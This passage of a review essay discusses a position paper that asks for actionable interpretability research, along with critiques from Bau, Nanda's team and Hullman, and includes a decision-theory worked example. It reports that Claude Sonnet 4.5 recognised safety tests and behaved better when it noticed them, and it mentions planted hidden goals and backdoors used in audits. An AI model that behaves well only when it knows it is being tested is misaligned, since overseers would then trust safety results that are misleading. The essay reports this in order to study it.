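It is hard to know whether DOME would exist without the 2025 study, because editing methods based on Geva's view of MLPs, such as ROME and MEMIT, already existed. Zhang and colleagues took an account of the decoder and a way to inspect it from the study, and used both within about a year. That is a practical use of an interpretability finding, but most of the method comes from elsewhere. Reusch does not appear to have published an editing method yet.

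Mekonnen and colleagues are trying to solve the same problem without editing. They fine-tune the model on new documents, freeze it, and then train a small memory that adjusts the scores for the next identifier token. They update only a limited number of the memory's entries, choosing those that the new queries use often and earlier queries rarely used. This recovers much of the lost performance on old documents while only slightly reducing performance on new ones.

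*Computed, not Memorized* (2026) proposes better identifiers instead. In one common scheme, the last digit of an identifier is a counter that separates similar documents, so a model cannot predict it from a new document's content. In the comparison, the proposed identifiers outperformed the other designs on documents the model had not seen in training. If owners can avoid the problem by choosing different identifiers, they will have less need for DOME.

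### The position paper's other cases

Orgad and colleagues cite many examples of interpretability in use, and they vary a lot in how much interpretability contributed.

One of the more unusual practical uses is in chess. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in its activations that correspond to strategic ideas, selected ones that were new to human players, and used them to teach grandmasters. This fits the definition of actionable well, because chess players act on the finding to play better. But the grandmasters might also have learned something just by studying AlphaZero's games. Orgad and colleagues ask other researchers to compare their methods with simpler alternatives, but they mention no such comparison for the chess work.

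The Mamba case could be much more important because it concerns the design of new models. An induction head is a part of a language model that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". This helps the model pick up patterns from the text it is given. State-space models, an alternative design that compresses earlier text into a running summary, traditionally had no comparable mechanism. Mamba is a state-space model that updates its summary differently depending on the current input, so it can keep some information and discard the rest.

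According to Orgad and colleagues, the discovery of induction heads directly influenced this part of Mamba's design. They support this with only one sentence and a citation, which is not enough to establish a direct influence. Mamba's designers could also have learned that older state-space models were bad at recalling earlier text by testing them, without knowing how other models do it. But those tests would not have given them an example of a mechanism that works. The case is plausible but weaker evidence than DOME, where the layer experiments show what happens when someone edits in the wrong place.

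The routing case shouldn't count as a practical use of interpretability. A routing system sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if the cheap model's answer looks unreliable. In the main text, Orgad and colleagues cite a system that matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost, in a passage about using a model's internals to predict its errors. In the appendix, they acknowledge that this system uses a separate scoring function "rather than interpretability techniques directly". The savings show how valuable it can be to predict errors well, but a detector that reads a model's activations would have to beat a scoring function that doesn't need them.

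Two less prominent examples are more convincing. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that a language model given several documents pays more attention to the relevant ones, even when it doesn't use them in its answer. They used this to reorder the documents before the model answered, which improved its answers. The reordering follows directly from the finding and would make little sense without it. Agia and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model, to choose demonstrations for training robots. They got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

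Developers also use interpretability when they assess a model for release. Orgad and colleagues cite the safety audit of Claude in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. They place the audit in their top category, high on both concreteness and validation.

That rating is hard to check against the paper's own definition, which requires a decision that people would not have made otherwise. Orgad and colleagues don't say what Anthropic did differently because of the analysis. If the audit had delayed the release or led to further training, it would clearly qualify. If it confirmed a decision to release the model, it might still have been worth doing, because it gave the developer better grounds for confidence. But under a strict reading of the definition, an audit that finds nothing wrong and changes nothing isn't actionable, which seems odd when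 auditing is one of the main uses people hope interpretability will have.

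## What do other researchers say for and against the demand?

Few researchers have replied directly to Reusch and her co-authors. The main one is Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people make decisions with data. The other critics were responding to someone else or making their own proposals, but their arguments are also relevant to the paper, and Reusch and her co-authors answer some of them.

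### The case for curiosity

At the 2025 workshop, someone asked the panel how to interest outsiders in interpretability. One panellist joked that there was no need to convince them, and that people who didn't believe in scientific understanding could go and add more GPUs instead. An attendee later wrote that the audience applauded, and that every panellist then admitted the matter was more complicated. The applause probably came partly from frustration. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says people in the field are used to reactions ranging "from skepticism to dismissal".

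David Bau argues for the same view in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which responds to a proposal by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, not to Reusch's group. His example is Galileo, who built a telescope in 1609 and showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away. They doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for which there was "no practical reason", and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because researchers now have a second example of intelligence and can take it apart.

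Orgad and colleagues reply that actionability is a yardstick, not an entry requirement, but this answers only part of the objection. They summarise Bau as saying that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to something useful. That is an argument for patience, which is compatible with using actionability as a yardstick. Bau also argues that researchers should ask what thinking and meaning are even if the answers have no practical use. A study that answered such a question but never led to any action would stay at the bottom of both of the paper's scales. Orgad and colleagues could still welcome the study, but they couldn't use their yardstick to explain its value.

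In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Bau thinks the most important goal of interpretability is to expand what people understand, and his example is the AlphaZero chess study, which Orgad and colleagues also praise. He considers the 2022 fact-editing study he co-wrote with Kevin Meng to be fundamental science, yet it is one of the position paper's main examples of actionable work.

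A reader of Bau's essay objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to clarify the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The exchange suggests judging basic research by whether it helps settle a question that people already have good reason to care about, a test the position paper doesn't offer.

### Useful for what?

Bau was answering the proposal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025). Nanda's team at DeepMind announced that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse-engineering of models. It now wants its work to contribute to a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Under this approach, a researcher first picks a "North Star", a meaningful step towards that goal, and then a "proxy task", something she can measure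 on today's models that tracks progress towards the North Star.

Their main example comes from the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Orgad and colleagues also cite. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. So interpretability corrected a misleading safety result, a benefit that the position paper doesn't state explicitly. Nanda and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic changed any decision because of the new figure.

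The method was one of the simplest forms of steering, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) took this result as a lesson about his own team's work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it got them to reproduce a model's activations more accurately, but this didn't show whether they were useful. The team learned more by trying them on specific tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but that simpler methods are better when a researcher knows what she wants to find.

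This is good independent support for testing against baselines, because the team went against its own earlier commitment. But Nanda and colleagues are stricter about exploration than the position paper is. They suggest following one's curiosity for about two weeks, then looking for a task that shows the findings are true and useful, and extending the deadline only once. They accept that undirected science may produce the biggest discoveries and that part of the field should pursue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

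One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The post itself gives a more practical objection. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Nanda and colleagues think most readers shouldn't work this freely. But their best example came from a team that works more loosely than they advise, and this favours using the demand as a standard for finished work rather than as a deadline for work in progress.

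### Whether better models are a benefit

Orgad and colleagues cite Nanda's team among those who treat safety as the only goal that counts. The team's post is less strict, since it addresses readers who share the team's goals and welcomes applications in other areas. But other writers the paper cites do object to using interpretability to improve performance. They call this a "dual use" problem, because an insight that helps repair a model may also help someone build a more powerful one sooner.

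Reusch and her co-authors answer in one sentence, which says that they prefer a broader framework "centered on human users" that includes both safety and performance but doesn't address the risk. Elsewhere they list as an advantage that interpretability could "accelerate progress" by narrowing down which model designs are worth trying. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would see that as a drawback.

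The objection matters more the more interpretability speeds up model development. If interpretability did shape the design of Mamba, which is uncertain, that is both one of the paper's biggest success stories and a good example of what the critics fear. The objection would grow stronger if researchers followed the paper's advice and got better at guiding model design. The authors could respond by adding a step to their checklist in which researchers consider who else might use a finding, and for what.

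Switching to basic science wouldn't remove the risk either. Another commenter on the DeepMind post asked whether curiosity hadn't been the main driver of AI progress until recently.

### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The organisers' newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), announced the workshop for 10 or 11 July in Seoul. The previous workshop attracted more than 600 people.

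Ambitious researchers want to understand a model well enough to give strong guarantees about it, such as that it isn't deceiving anyone. Pragmatic researchers answer that partial understanding has already proved useful and that near-complete understanding still looks far away. The tests that Reusch and her co-authors set favour pragmatic work, since a simple steering method can beat a baseline today. But they also claim that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability. That claim depends on ambitious work, because steering a model successfully doesn't show that it has no hidden goals.

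In the blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that avoid it. In Yogesh's view, the projects that survive are those that beat these methods, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Yogesh is criticising pragmatic interpretability in general, but the same argument applies to the position paper's baseline test.

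Orgad and colleagues could point out that they also test faithfulness. Nanda and colleagues have a better answer, that a task can test understanding directly. In one study they describe, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The task has a right answer, and finding it requires learning something true about the model. But someone has to plant the goal, so success may not carry over to goals that a model picks up by itself.

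### Hullman's alternative

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman responds to both the position paper and the DeepMind post. She agrees that researchers should test their methods on concrete tasks, but thinks neither proposal defines a concrete task precisely enough. If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may be bad, the task may have been too easy or too hard, or the participants may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

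She wants researchers to define five things:

- the possible states of the world, such as whether an answer is right or wrong
- the actions a person can take
- the signal, meaning the information the person sees before acting
- a scoring rule, which gives a value to each combination of action and state
- the probability of each combination of signal and state

With these, a researcher can calculate the best average score anyone could achieve with the signal, and the best score without it. The difference is the value of the signal. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, write this in a form equivalent to

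Δ = E<sub>*v*</sub>[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*u*(*a*, *s*))

where *u* is the score for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *v* is the signal. The first term lets the person choose a different action for each signal. The second makes her choose one action for every case.

In an invented example, a model gets 20% of its answers wrong. Releasing a right answer is worth 1, releasing a wrong one is worth −3, and passing the question to a person is worth 0. If the owner releases every answer, the average value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20, which is better than the 0 from passing every question to a person.

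Now a researcher builds a probe, a detector that reads the model's activations. It flags 75% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, and the owner sends every flagged question to a person. A simpler confidence score, which doesn't use the activations, flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| Signal | Right answers released (% of all answers) | Wrong answers released (% of all answers) | Average value |
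|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Confidence score | 72 | 6 | 0.54 |
| Probe | 72 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Perfect detector | 80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The probe improves on having no signal by 0.37, but on the confidence score by only 0.03. The second figure matters more to an owner who already has the confidence score and has to choose between it and the probe. She could also use both. If they miss errors independently and she passes on anything that either one flags, the average value is about 0.60.

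The scoring rule can change the conclusion. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 13 instead of 3, the confidence score becomes worthless, because the owner would do better to pass every question to a person, but the probe is still worth 0.07. If the penalty is 20, the probe is worthless too. If a paper reported only the detection rates, the owner couldn't tell which of these cases applied to her.

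### What the framework can and can't measure

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation computed from the model's input and prediction if she already has both. Real people can still benefit, because they don't use all the information in front of them. Hullman concludes that researchers should check how much an ideal decision-maker could gain on a task before testing explanations on it.

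The proof applies better to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient is ill than to a safety auditor, who is uncertain about the model itself. If the model has a backdoor, for instance, the auditor may learn something from its activations that isn't in the prompt or answer.

When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, they found that highlighting the words that mattered to the model improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words improved it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the choice of words may explain little of the benefit. In a second experiment, on judging whether reviews were positive, explanations made almost no difference. Most contained little useful information that people weren't already using.

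They also tried the framework on an audit to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments, using up to five sparse autoencoder features. Three features contained nearly all the information needed, but they raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4. A language model acted as the auditor, so the result is weak evidence of how well human auditors would use the features.

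Hullman's framework would make the position paper's validation scale much more precise, especially for decisions about when to trust a model. It is less helpful for a study like Mor Geva's work on MLPs, because nobody could have listed the actions it might lead to when her team published it. The position paper's concreteness scale at least describes research at that stage. Hullman also accepts that choosing which decision problem to study is partly subjective.

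### The missing experts

The attendee who described the panel complained instead that the 2025 workshop paid too little attention to experts in the fields where people use AI. In the essay's medical example, a model that people can read directly, without a separate explanation, showed that patients with asthma had a low risk of dying from pneumonia. A doctor can see that this pattern in the records doesn't mean asthma protects anyone, but a computer scientist might not, and the doctor's judgement would be hard to automate.

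One workshop speaker, Eric Wong, did address the problem in *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*. He said domain experts have "largely stayed away" after years of interpretability research because they don't know what to do with the explanations, which are often unclear and don't match how they think. He proposed explanations with mathematical guarantees about what they mean, and benchmarks that measure how well explanations agree with expert knowledge. The attendee credited much of the practical value of Wong's research to his collaborators, including specialists in astronomy and healthcare, and argued that finding new uses would take similar partnerships.

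Wong later co-wrote the position paper, which includes domain experts among its audiences and says that a clinician's complaints can help engineers find faults. But its checklist leaves out involving an expert in choosing the problem, which the attendee thought mattered most.

One study shows how easily these experts can be overlooked. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight "experts" as they used steering to correct an image-recognition model, but all eight were machine-learning researchers or engineers. In one task, words written on an image misled the model. In the other, changing a person's sex in the picture changed the job the model assigned. Participants first looked at which features had influenced the prediction, and could then turn features up or down and watch the result.

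All eight participants corrected both faults, and six said afterwards that they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond. This supports the position paper's idea that acting on an explanation is a way to test it. However, one participant fixed the first fault after four attempts without working out what was wrong, so a successful correction doesn't prove that the person who made it understood the problem. Only one of the eight understood what the steering control did.

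Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were easy, because the cause was visible in the pictures. Participants also always used steering second, when they already knew the case. Several worried that correcting one image might not help with others or might cause new errors. The study gives some evidence that steering helps engineers investigate a model, but we can't tell from it whether a radiologist would find steering useful.

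### Support from close colleagues

Two of the clearest supporters work closely with Reusch or her co-authors. Byron Wallace, a co-author of the paper, taught *Actionable Interpretability*, a Northeastern seminar on uses for both model builders and domain experts. The readings covered a fair amount of opposing evidence, including work arguing that sparse autoencoders can seem to interpret models with random weights, and that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Half of the grade came from a project in which students applied interpretability methods.

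Reusch's supervisor, Yonatan Belinkov, argued in his 2025 talk that interpretability is good for scientific insight, efficient repairs and monitoring new abilities. He gave examples of repairs from his group's work. To remove personal information from a language model, Belinkov and his colleagues translated selected neurons into the words they promote, reduced the weight of the sensitive ones, and wrote the result back into the model. To make a model less likely to explain how to create a virus, they found the features linked to that knowledge and fine-tuned the model to stop activating them.

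He acknowledged that models still make silly mistakes, such as saying that half a decade is 2.5 years, and that interpretability hasn't fixed them. He also said that most studies still cover simple tasks and small models, and take a lot of work. Like Reusch and her co-authors, he called for better evaluation. He also called for automation and new algorithms, whereas they say that new methods are not the main thing missing.
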